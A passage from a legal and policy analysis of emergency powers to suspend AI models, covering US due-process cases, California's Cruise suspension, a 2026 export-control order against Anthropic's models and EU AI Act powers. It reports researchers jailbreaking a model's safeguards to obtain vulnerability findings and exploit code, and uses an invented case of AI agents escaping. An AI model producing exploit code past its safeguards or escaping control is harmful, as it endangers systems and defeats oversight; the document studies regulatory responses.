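With AI, the remedy may take a long time. Suppose the reports of escapes in the invented case keep doubling every quarter, and hospitals need a year to replace the agents they depend on. In that year, reports will rise from 40 a quarter to 640. If the law lets the office act only when a disaster is imminent, at 640 reports, the hospitals will still need another year to replace their agents.

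The federal surface-mining law of 1977 handles this better because it treats a danger to the public as imminent if the condition could reasonably be expected to cause substantial physical harm before anyone can correct it. Whether a danger is imminent therefore depends on how long the remedy takes. Under that definition, forty reports might be enough if replacing the agents took a year, although the office would still need evidence that escapes could lead to serious physical harm.

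Companies can also make an emergency order harder to justify by taking voluntary steps. In 2006, unions asked OSHA for an emergency standard on diacetyl, a butter flavouring linked to severe lung disease. OSHA later said that the danger might have been grave enough, but that it was harder to show a standard was necessary because manufacturers had begun to remove the chemical. That may have been a good result for workers, but FirstEnergy's offer to the NRC shows that a company can also use modest concessions to avoid a stronger order.

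A deadline for ordinary regulation may be more effective against a slow danger than an emergency power. Environmental Law Reporter's *Public Citizen Health Research Group v. Auchter* summarises a case about ethylene oxide, a toxic gas. The court would not force OSHA to declare an emergency, partly because companies had voluntarily reduced exposure. But it found that OSHA had unreasonably delayed by knowing of the risk for 18 months without proposing a rule, and ordered the agency to act.

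### California's suspension of Cruise

California used a broader standard against Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a vehicle hit a pedestrian, who fell into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked hard and stopped. It then tried to pull over with the pedestrian underneath, travelling about 20 feet and reaching 7 miles per hour.

Cruise met state officials the next day. According to the California DMV's suspension order (2023), the video Cruise showed them ended when the car first stopped, and the company did not mention the second movement. The department learned of it from another agency, asked for the rest of the footage and received it on 13 October. Cruise disputed this account and said it had shared the full video, according to Axios' *California suspends Cruise driverless vehicles in San Francisco* (2023).

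On 24 October, 11 days after it received the footage, the DMV suspended Cruise's permits to test driverless cars and to offer rides in them. In its order on testing, the DMV gave two grounds: the car's behaviour indicated that Cruise's vehicles "may lack the ability" to respond safely when a pedestrian is involved, and Cruise's failure to disclose the movement had made it harder for the DMV to judge whether the cars were safe.

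In the Cruise case, the DMV relied on a single crash, involving a car that was not operating under the testing permit. The department reasoned that the test cars might behave the same way, and that letting them run until it knew more was an unreasonable risk. Uncertainty about the cars therefore counted in favour of suspension, and Cruise had to show that it had corrected the problem before it could resume testing. OSHA had far more evidence but lost, because it had to show how many lives a standard would save in six months.

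The second ground would be useful for AI, where officials depend on what developers tell them. If hiding a relevant fact is itself a reason for suspension, a developer has less to gain by hiding it. But it needs care, because an official could treat an honest mistake, or a dispute over what someone said at a meeting, as concealment.

Cruise stopped its driverless operations across the country two days after the suspension. In November 2024, it admitted submitting a false report to federal regulators about the crash and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business the next month. The suspension was probably one of several reasons, since robotaxis were also expensive to develop and faced strong competition.

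The suspension had no end date and covered the whole driverless fleet. California's newer rules allow narrower measures. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes limits on the size of a company's fleet and on where, how fast and in what weather its cars may drive. An official who can keep cars off busy streets may act earlier than one whose only choice is to stop them all. The rules also require companies to report both failures and miles travelled, so the department can tell whether an increase in failures comes from a higher failure rate or a larger fleet.

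### When the hearing can come afterwards

The US Constitution forbids the government to take anyone's liberty or property, including a company's property, without due process of law. The government must usually hold some kind of hearing first. The Supreme Court accepted an exception in *North American Cold Storage v. Chicago* (1908). City inspectors believed that 47 barrels of poultry in a warehouse had gone bad, and they wanted to destroy the poultry without a hearing. The court allowed this because rotten food was a danger to health and the owner could sue afterwards. In that lawsuit, the officials would have to prove that the poultry had been unfit to eat.

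*Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) set out the test that courts still use. George Eldridge lost his disability benefits before he had an oral hearing. The U.S. Supreme Court weighed three factors:

1. the private interest that the official action affects;
2. the risk of a mistake under the existing procedure, and how much extra safeguards would reduce it;
3. the government's interest, including the cost of the extra safeguards.

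Eldridge lost. He would get all the missed payments back if he won his appeal, and the decision to stop them depended mostly on medical reports, which he could answer in writing before the payments stopped. The court acknowledged that an appeal took more than a year and that the wait could cause real hardship. But disability benefits, unlike welfare, did not depend on financial need, so it thought fewer people would be left with nothing to live on.

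*Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981) applied the emergency exception to orders that stop work at a mine. The U.S. Supreme Court held that officials may act before a hearing when public health and safety require speed, and it pointed to the objective criteria that limited their use of the power. A mine owner could also ask for temporary relief from a stop order, and under the U.S. Code the Secretary had five days to decide.

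In *Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation v. Mallen* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court allowed a longer wait. A grand jury had indicted the president of a small Iowa bank for making false statements, and the FDIC suspended him without a prior hearing. The law allowed up to 90 days between his request for a hearing and a final decision. The justices unanimously held that a 90-day wait would usually be acceptable, partly because the indictment gave independent assurance that the suspension had a basis. An earlier version of the law gave the FDIC no standard for suspensions and gave suspended bankers no right to a hearing. Congress added both in 1978, after a lower court ruled against the FDIC.

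*Barry v. Barchi* (1979) limits the exception. New York suspended a racehorse trainer for 15 days after one of his horses failed a drug test. The Supreme Court accepted that the state could suspend him before a full hearing, but found the procedure unconstitutional because it did not guarantee a prompt hearing afterwards. He could have served the entire suspension before anyone decided whether he deserved it.

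### Fair notice, reasons and authority

Due process also requires fair notice of what the law forbids, which the drivers in Montana did not have. In *FCC v. Fox* (2012), the Supreme Court set aside a regulator's findings against broadcasters because the regulator had tightened its policy on brief indecency after they aired the programmes. Fair notice limits punishment for past conduct more than orders about the future. An office could probably order a developer to stop using an agent that poses an "unreasonable risk", but it would find it harder to fine the developer for last month's use if nobody could have known it was forbidden.

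An emergency order also needs good reasons from the start. In the asbestos case, the Fifth Circuit judged OSHA on the reasons it gave when it acted. OSHA had argued that its order would save at least 80 lives, so the judges did not decide whether a risk of far fewer deaths would also be a grave danger. OSHA might have done better to defend a cautious estimate. In *Ohio v. EPA* (2024), the Supreme Court paused a federal air-pollution plan because the agency had probably not explained whether its limits still made sense if some states dropped out. Officials who write an order in a few days can easily leave a similar gap in their reasoning.

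Congress may not hand its lawmaking power to an agency without guidance, but this limit is weak in practice. The Supreme Court last struck down a federal law on this ground in 1935. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), it upheld a fee that pays for telephone and internet access because Congress had set out the policy and its limits. Courts would probably uphold an AI law that required officials to prevent "unreasonable risk" and listed the factors to weigh.

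A more serious danger is that judges will read the power narrowly. Since *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), they no longer have to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, although Congress can still give the agency discretion. *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) requires agencies to have clear authority from Congress for decisions of vast economic and political importance. In *Learning Resources v. Trump* (2026), the Supreme Court held that a law on economic emergencies did not let the president impose tariffs. A law that expressly allows officials to suspend an AI model would be much harder to challenge on these grounds. Export-control law, which the government used against AI models in 2026, exempts officials from many of the usual procedural rules.

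### Weighing a 30-day suspension of an AI model

Suppose the office in the invented case orders a developer to suspend its agents for 30 days, without a hearing, while it investigates the forty escapes. A court would start with the developer's interest. The suspension costs $200 million, the same as the one-month limit in the earlier calculation. Unlike Eldridge, who could have recovered every missed payment, the developer probably cannot recover lost sales from the government, and some customers may never return. But a large company can usually survive a month without one product. The loss is serious enough to require a prompt hearing, but probably not before the suspension begins.

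The risk of a mistaken suspension depends on what the law requires the office to find. If the office must find that the agents are dangerous but suspends them on a 10% chance that they are, nine out of ten suspensions will be mistakes. A 10% chance may be enough if the office must instead find an unreasonable risk, and the suspension can then be correct even if the agents turn out to be harmless.

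A hearing would then mainly correct errors in the evidence. The developer might show that two reports described the same escape, or that it had run four times as many agents. It can make most of these points in writing with logs and test results, which play the same role as Eldridge's medical reports. If the office accuses the developer of hiding something, the case depends on whom to believe, and the developer has a stronger claim to be allowed to question witnesses.

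The last factor is the government's interest. Extra hearings for everyone who loses disability benefits would be expensive, but an AI office would suspend few models, so it could not easily argue that hearings cost too much. Its stronger argument would be that people may be hurt while a hearing takes place.

The earlier figures (a 10% chance of a $100 billion loss, half of it avoidable) show when that argument works. Assume that a hearing takes ten days and lifts only mistaken suspensions. If a real danger has a 10% chance of striking in a given month, it has about a 3.5% chance of striking in ten days, so holding the hearing first has an expected cost of about $170 million. If the office acts first, a mistaken suspension lasts ten days and costs about $67 million. A prior hearing would save at most that amount, so the office should act first.

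If the danger has only a 1% chance of causing harm within a month, a ten-day delay has an expected cost of about $17 million. In that case, the hearing should come first if it would prevent more than about a quarter of the suspensions. A slow danger weakens the case for skipping the hearing and also leaves time to hold one.

A court would therefore probably accept the suspension if the office had evidence that serious harm could come soon, gave its reasons the same day and heard the developer within about ten days. The office's weak point is that, unlike the FDIC in *Mallen*, it has no indictment to show that someone independent has examined the evidence. A test by an outside laboratory or the developer's own reports could partly make up for this.

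European law reaches similar results through proportionality and the right to be heard. A measure must suit its aim, be no stricter than necessary and impose no burden out of proportion to its benefit. If keeping the agents out of hospitals would protect the public, a regulator would struggle to justify suspending them completely. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights also entitles people to a hearing before EU officials take an individual measure that harms them. An emergency can postpone that hearing. In 2011, the EU's Court of Justice accepted that officials could freeze the assets of a group suspected of terrorism without telling it first, because a warning would let the group move its money. However, they had to hear the group before renewing the freeze. Regulators also don't need full proof of harm. In *Pfizer v Council* (2002), an EU court upheld a ban on an antibiotic in animal feed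 while the science was still uncertain, although it ruled out measures based on a purely hypothetical risk.

### Is a later hearing good enough?

Critics of emergency powers can argue that a later hearing comes too late. A developer that wins after the 30 days has lost a month of sales and perhaps its best customers. The announcement can also do damage. Asbestos manufacturers complained that the word "emergency" would drive buyers to other products, and the judges who ruled in their favour admitted they could not undo any such harm. A suspended company also has a strong reason to accept the regulator's conditions, even if the order is unlawful, so a court may never examine the order.

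Unlawful emergency orders are not rare, if OSHA's record on workplace standards is a guide. Courts blocked all or part of six of the eight challenged emergency standards. When the Fifth Circuit blocked the vaccination standard, it called any interest OSHA had in enforcing an unlawful standard "illegitimate", according to Sullivan & Cromwell's *OSHA COVID-19 ETS*.

Defenders of suspending first can reply that a mistaken suspension costs money for a limited time, while a mistaken delay can lead to deaths, which no later hearing can reverse. Courts can also act quickly, as one did in blocking the vaccination standard within a day. A suspension also gives the developer a reason to hand over its data, because it loses sales every day the suspension lasts, whereas beforehand it gains time by answering questions slowly.

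This reply depends on a prompt hearing, which a statutory deadline does not guarantee. In *Mullins Coal Co. v. Clark* (Environmental Law Reporter, 1985), a mining company asked for relief from a stop order. The Secretary of the Interior missed the five-day deadline, and the court held that the company did not have to keep pursuing its case within the agency. The company could then go to court, but it still had to bear the delay. A law could protect companies better by making the order lapse when officials miss the deadline.

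The person who holds the hearing must also be independent enough to overturn the order. Cruise could ask for a hearing before the DMV's director or the director's representative, so the department would have reviewed its own decision. Renewals also need limits, because an office that can keep renewing a 30-day suspension on the same forty reports can ban the developer indefinitely. Requiring new evidence for each renewal would prevent this, as long as the developer cannot block renewal by withholding its data.

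The law could also compensate a developer when the office had no reasonable basis for its order. The developer could then recover some of its losses, which would put it in a position closer to Eldridge's. But officials already tend to wait too long, and the prospect of paying $200 million for a mistake would give them another reason not to act.

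## What happened when the US government restricted AI models at its discretion in 2026?

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, that it needed a licence to let any foreign national use its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The department withdrew the order on 30 June, and access returned on 1 July.

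No trigger in US law required the department to act. It used export controls, which a 2024 LawAI memo had listed among the existing powers that officials could use on frontier models. According to *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026), the government had never before used them to stop access to a commercial AI model already in wide public use. Three months earlier, the Defense Department had used different powers to exclude Anthropic from military work, and courts have since disagreed about whether it could.

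### One day from the first call to the order

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model. Fable 5, the public version, has safeguards that block help with cyberattacks. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards (a "jailbreak"). Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the model then identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

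Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that Amazon called administration officials on the evening of Thursday 11 June, and that at least five other companies called that night or the next morning. Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", and offered no details.

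Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 in a letter that took effect immediately. The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). A Bloomberg report, carried in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), says that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. Users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

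The government therefore went from a private warning to a binding order in about a day. FSOC took 17 months to designate MetLife, and California's DMV suspended Cruise 11 days after receiving the full crash video. Whatever went wrong in June, officials did not wait for irrefutable proof the way nuclear regulators had at Davis-Besse.

### What the government and Anthropic dispute

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump and his former AI czar, gave the fullest public defence of the order. He said a trusted partner had found the jailbreak, officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or pull the model, and Amodei had refused. According to Tom's Hardware, Sacks said the administration then acted "reluctantly" and wanted to lift the restriction once Anthropic had patched the flaw. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls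 on latest AI models*, an unnamed senior official said the company had not taken the request seriously enough.

Anthropic's account differs on nearly every important point. A source close to the company told Fox Business that Anthropic had never refused to fix anything and had received no details to work with. Another source told Axios that Anthropic had notified the government several times of the planned 9 June release and that nobody had objected. The company also says that government testers spent weeks before the launch trying to break Fable 5's safeguards.

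Anthropic's main argument was that the jailbreak revealed nothing new. It ran its own tests on less capable models, including some from other developers, and reports that many could find the same vulnerabilities and that every one it tried could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic also chose to show Amazon's report to an outside expert, Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security. After reading it, she told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report.

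In July, Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). Kessler heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls. When a member asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI, the department's AI testing centre. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers have since tested both the old and new safeguards and agree that they are extraordinarily strong. If so, the department's own experts rated the safeguards more highly than its order implied, but Anthropic is the only source for their opinion.

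In the earlier formula, p × e × L > C, the two sides disagree mostly about e, the share of the danger that the order could avert. If weaker models that stayed on sale could produce everything that Amazon's researchers got from Fable 5, removing Fable 5 averted almost none of the danger, however large the possible loss. Officials can reply that safeguards with one hole may have others. The model behind those safeguards, according to Anthropic, finds and exploits vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled humans. An administration official told Axios that no other model had passed the bar that Mythos set.

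That reply seems reasonable in treating the jailbreak as a signal about the safeguards, but such a signal is first of all a reason to test them urgently. It justifies switching the models off before the test only if a serious attack was likely within the few days a test would take.

Semafor reported, citing unnamed sources, that officials suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak. This is the claim most relevant to the question, but it is unconfirmed, and Nolan notes that Semafor could not establish what evidence the officials had. Anthropic said the White House never raised Chinese access with it. It is also unclear whether Amazon tested Fable 5 on its own initiative or at the government's request. Kessler would neither confirm nor deny that Amazon's chief executive had contacted the White House.

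### Is using a model remotely an "export"?

Lutnick's order took the form of an "is informed" letter, in which BIS privately tells a company that it now needs a licence for certain transactions. BIS does not have to publish the letter or invite comments first. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the Commerce Department had used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China. The letter to Anthropic covered every foreign national in the world, including those on Anthropic's staff.

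Lutnick cited two provisions, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out:

- Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets BIS require a licence when there is an "unacceptable risk" that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, such as China and Russia.
- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorises interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

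Both are standards, and neither includes a threshold. The law firm thinks the models' reported abilities give the worry about foreign military intelligence some factual basis. But it found no precedent for using that worry to require a licence for every foreign person, in every country and for every purpose.

Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House raised a procedural problem with the other provision. In a letter, the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they asked whether the department had completed the interagency and public notice process that the Act requires before officials identify an emerging technology. Kessler later testified that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one for an "is informed" letter.

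Even a sound procedure would not have settled whether using the model remotely counted as an export that could require a license. Someone who sends a model's weights abroad is clearly exporting technology. But an ordinary user of Fable 5 sends a request to Anthropic's computers and gets back an answer, without ever receiving the weights. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that using software remotely is not an export if no underlying technology or source code changes hands. Those opinions were still on its website in June.

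Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers how the department might get around them. The department could argue that access gradually gives away the technology through distillation, in which a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. The essay finds an analogy in the existing rules that weakens this argument. Engineers can sometimes, with difficulty, reconstruct a program's source code from the version a computer runs, but the regulations do not treat showing that version to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

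Another theory is that some answers are controlled technology because they contain information needed to build tools for cyberattacks. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thinks this theory is arguable. But it would cover only dangerous answers, and the order covered every answer, including help with a spreadsheet. To defend a ban that broad, the department would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not separate dangerous answers from harmless ones, which is disputed.

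In January 2026, the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access. Mayer Brown reads the bill as a sign that BIS lacks this power today. The bill is some evidence of that, but legislators also pass laws to confirm powers an agency may already have. Before the letter became public, Rozenshtein called the legal basis plausible. The Harvard essay, written afterward, calls it "novel and uncertain".

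The choice of export law also produced a remedy that didn't fit the risk. Export law restricts access by nationality, but anyone could have used the jailbreak, including Americans. If Anthropic had been able to verify its users' nationality, it could have complied with the order while leaving Fable 5 available to every US citizen, with the flaw unfixed. The order also barred Anthropic's foreign researchers from the models, and some of them may have been the people best placed to fix the flaw. A law written for AI models could have allowed a narrower order, such as one restricting only their cybersecurity functions.

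Other existing powers fit no better. The law on economic emergencies covers some online services, but it forbids controls on "informational materials", which arguably include a model's answers. A 2019 executive order on foreign threats to communications technology targets imports. The Defense Production Act, which officials also considered applying to Anthropic, is meant to secure goods the country needs, so using it would have implied that the company was essential to national security.

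### How the order ended without a ruling

Courts have less power to overturn an export order than most other federal decisions. The Export Control Reform Act exempts officials from the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law that lets judges set aside arbitrary decisions. A company challenging an order is mostly limited to arguing that officials went beyond the statute or violated the Constitution.

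Anthropic complied and negotiated, but one of its customers, the legal technology company Legion LegalTech, sued in Washington on 23 June and asked a judge to vacate the order (The Next Web, 2026). MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) quotes the company's complaint that it had a contractual right to Fable 5, which was "integral" to its platform. That is a strong claim, because Fable 5 had been on sale for three days when the order arrived. The Commerce Department withdrew the controls a week after the suit, which probably left the judge little to decide. Whether remote use is an export remains an open question.

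The government withdrew the controls in two steps. On 26 June, Lutnick let named organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 without a licence. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards than Fable 5, so restoring access to it first makes sense if officials trusted the users more than the safeguards. On 30 June, he lifted the controls on both models, citing BIS's evaluation of the risks "now presented", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

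By then Anthropic had trained a new filter, which it says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The filter also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Anthropic had also made broader promises, including earlier government access to new models and their safeguards, staff to help the testers, and a large allocation of computing power for government research. In a letter of 26 June, Lutnick welcomed the company's commitment to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

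If the department lifted the order because of the new filter, the order worked as an emergency measure should, ending once the danger had passed. But if it lifted the order because of the promises, officials used a suspension to obtain commitments that no statute requires. The House members had asked on 18 June what criteria the department would use for lifting the restriction, and an answer published then would have made it possible to tell which reason applied.

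### The Pentagon's supply-chain designation

The Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, acted against Anthropic because the company refused to let Claude be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic had a $200 million contract with the department, which wanted the company to allow "all lawful uses". When negotiations failed, Secretary Pete Hegseth announced on 27 February that he would remove Anthropic from the military's supply chain, and on 3 March he formally designated it a supply-chain risk.

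He relied on two statutes with different definitions, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct creates the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person might do | Sabotage or subvert a system | Sabotage a product, add unwanted functions maliciously, "or otherwise manipulate" it |
| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
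| Ruling | Set aside on 27 August | Upheld on 25 September by two votes to one |

Judge Rita Lin, in California, held that a supplier that openly enforces its contract terms is not an adversary committing sabotage. She also found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public statements and had denied it the hearing it was owed before the government acted against it.

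In Washington, the outcome depended on the meaning of "manipulate". Anthropic argued that the statute requires bad intent. Judge Gregory Katsas, for the majority, answered that it covers what a supplier does to a product, whatever the motive. The majority found that Anthropic had manipulated Claude's design by training it to decline certain tasks, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. It thought the department could reasonably fear that a defence system built on Claude might fail when needed. It also rejected the retaliation claim, reasoning that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term.

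Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, objecting that a contractor must now "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat" (quoted in MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*). She thought Congress had meant to protect government systems from threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries. Joel Thayer defends the designation in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), a statement from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with the president. He argues that the armed forces cannot depend on a supplier that reserves control over lawful military uses. That is a good reason to buy from another supplier, but a weaker reason to tell every military contractor to stop using Claude in its defence work, which the designation also did.

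Congress required Hegseth to find, among other things, that the exclusion was necessary to protect national security and that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available. He also found an "urgent national security interest", which let him act before Anthropic could respond. The department then allowed up to 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. This doesn't prove that the urgency was invented, since replacing software takes time, but it is hard to see why the department could not have taken a week to hear from Anthropic first.

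Anthropic received notice on 4 March and the determination on 19 March. The majority held that this prompt notice, with a chance to contest the decision afterwards, satisfied due process. Seventeen former security officials, who served under presidents of both parties, disagree. In a brief described in MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, they argue that Hegseth announced his conclusion four days before he made the findings meant to support it. If they are right, he wrote the findings to fit a decision he had already made, so they did not restrain him.

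The same court had refused in April to pause the designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against interfering with the military's choice of AI during an active conflict. An official who calls a danger a national security matter can therefore expect more deference from courts than FSOC got over MetLife or OSHA got over asbestos.

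On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant it, because the court has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018. No decision had been reported by early December, so the designation under section 4713 was still in force. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) points out that the government "only had to win once". A company gains little from defeating one discretionary order if officials can impose the same restriction under another statute.

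### Executive Order 14409 and its secret threshold

Ten days before the export order, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, on advanced AI innovation and security. It directs agencies to set up a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government access to a new model for up to 30 days before release. Officials and developers can also choose "trusted partners" to get the model early.

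Testing a model before release has an advantage over what happened in June, because customers do not yet depend on it and outsiders cannot misuse it.

Early access to a model does not oblige the government to reach a decision. Anthropic says the government helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, knew the launch date, and raised no objection until three days after the release. Fox Business reports that officials had told Anthropic to expect the launch to be the first test case for the executive order. If both accounts are accurate, that test case ended with the government issuing an order under a different law.

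A classified test determines which models the framework covers, so the scheme has a threshold that the public cannot see. Secrecy makes the threshold harder to game, but it removes the advance certainty that LawAI valued in compute thresholds. It also prevents outsiders from checking whether officials apply the test consistently across companies. The framework itself is unpublished, so outsiders cannot tell what is supposed to happen when a model does badly.

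How voluntary the scheme is depends on what happens to a company that declines. Representative Ami Bera asked Kessler whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. Kessler replied that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the order's process. An administration official had already told Axios that any model at the level of Mythos or above would need to go through the government. Another person familiar with the matter called this "a de-facto licensing regime".

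### Were other companies treated the same way?

On 26 June, the day of Lutnick's second letter, OpenAI announced that it was releasing its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners first, at the government's request. OpenAI called this a short-term step while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process. The government had therefore restricted two leading developers in the same month. It made a request to OpenAI before release, but issued the other developer an order with criminal penalties after release.

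The government may have had good reasons for treating the two companies differently. OpenAI had not yet released its model, and officials say that Anthropic had already turned down a request. But Anthropic was also in court against the Defense Department. Sacks denied any connection between the two disputes, while Hegseth, as Rozenshtein recounts, took the export order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel the company. Dean Ball, who wrote with Ramakrishnan on regulating AI companies and briefly served in the Trump administration, said he could not tell whether the order was "lawfare" against Anthropic or extreme caution about national security. Nobody else outside the government can tell either, because there have been so few cases and the government has not published its reasons.

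Some critics partly blamed Anthropic. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher quoted by Fortune (2026), argued that a company describing its product as a munition in every press release should expect a government to believe it. Christopher Padilla, who ran export controls under President George W. Bush, welcomed the end of the order but told his followers that it illustrated "the risks of ad hoc, transactional policymaking", according to CyberScoop. At Kessler's hearing, the committee's senior Democrat complained that policy was being made by private letter, and a Republican, Keith Self, asked whether BIS should put more resources into enforcement or into writing rules in advance. Kessler answered that more regulation does not equal more national security.

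Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, under a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It objects to how officials used their power and interpreted the evidence, so the two sides disagree less than their language suggests.

### What the order cost customers

The customers who lost the models had no say in the dispute and a few hours' warning at most. They included security teams that used the models to find flaws in their own systems. More than a hundred executives from companies including Adobe, Zoom and Google wrote to Lutnick that the order had "taken the best models away from defenders", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*. In the earlier formula, the customers' loss of access adds to C, the cost of acting, and lowers e, because defenders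 who cannot find their flaws are easier to attack.

Acting early limited the disruption to users, since few organisations could have come to depend on Fable 5 in three days. Anthropic's older models also stayed available.

The damage abroad may outlast the order. Nolan quotes a former French prime minister, Édouard Philippe, who compared AI to electricity and warned that others can unplug infrastructure they control. Politicians in France and Britain used the episode to argue for AI that does not depend on American companies. If foreign customers move to models the US government cannot reach, it will have less power to restrict a dangerous one.

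The order may also have changed what companies are willing to tell officials. Ben Murphy, of the think tank Institute for Progress, warned that it could discourage developers from being open with the government about their models. So far the visible effect has been more openness, since Anthropic promised more access and OpenAI previewed its model before release. But a developer that gives officials a finished model to test can still choose not to tell them about a near miss in its own laboratory, and developers have had more reason to withhold such information since June.

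## What do AI laws and bills let officials do when no threshold is crossed?

In June 2026, the Commerce Department stopped Anthropic's models with an export law that Congress had not written for AI. Some newer laws and bills deal with AI directly. The EU's AI Act lets officials investigate and restrict a model without waiting for a trigger. California's law lets officials read and share incident reports, but not order a change. Two bills in the US Congress would let a federal official stop a model, one after a finding of imminent catastrophic risk and the other after an incident.

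### How the EU can act below its compute threshold

The AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which roughly means that a very capable model could do serious harm across the EU. Article 51 presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP qualifies. The European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel of independent experts.

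Annex XIII of the EU AI Act lists seven criteria for designation: the model's size, its training data, its training compute, the kinds of input and output it handles, its measured capabilities (including how autonomous it is and what tools it can use), its reach among businesses and its number of registered users. The Act sets a number only for business reach, presuming a high impact on the market once a model has at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. A small reasoning model like o1-mini could therefore qualify on its test results, however little compute went into training it.

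Like FSOC's designations, the Commission's designation adds duties without banning anything. The developer has to test the model, reduce its systemic risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. But the Commission does not need a two-thirds vote, as FSOC does, and the developer must wait six months before asking it to reconsider and must then give new reasons.

The scientific panel can also raise the alarm about a model that is already above the threshold. Article 90 lets it send a "qualified alert" when it has reason to suspect a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. The alert must set out facts and reasons, but a reasoned suspicion is enough. The Commission can then use a series of powers:

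1. Under Article 91, it can demand documents and any other information it needs to check that the developer is complying with the Act.
2. Under Article 92, its AI Office can test the model itself, if the documents are not enough or if it wants to investigate systemic risks.
3. Under Article 93, it can require the developer to reduce a risk if the test has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". It can also require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
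4. Under Article 101, it can fine a developer that refuses to cooperate up to 3% of its worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

This sequence fits the earlier calculation, in which a 1% suspicion justified a test but not a restriction. The fine also gives developers a reason to answer. Article 93 fits less well, because an order to reduce a risk depends on a test result, while a recall, the harsher measure, need only be "necessary and appropriate". EU courts would probably tighten the condition for a recall by requiring proportionality. The developer normally has at least ten working days to respond before the Commission imposes a measure, and can sue afterwards. The Act sets no end date for a restriction.

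The Commission has much less power over a model that is not yet on the market, because the AI Act exempts research, testing and development before release. The Commission may also not learn of near misses, because the Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as a death, serious damage to property or lasting disruption of critical infrastructure. Even after a well-founded alert, the Commission does not have to act, because under Article 90 it only "may" use its powers.

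The Commission has been able to enforce these rules only since 2 August 2026. By December it had held the powers for four months, which is too short a time to show how willing it is to use them. FSOC took more than four times as long to designate MetLife.

### What state officials can do with a report

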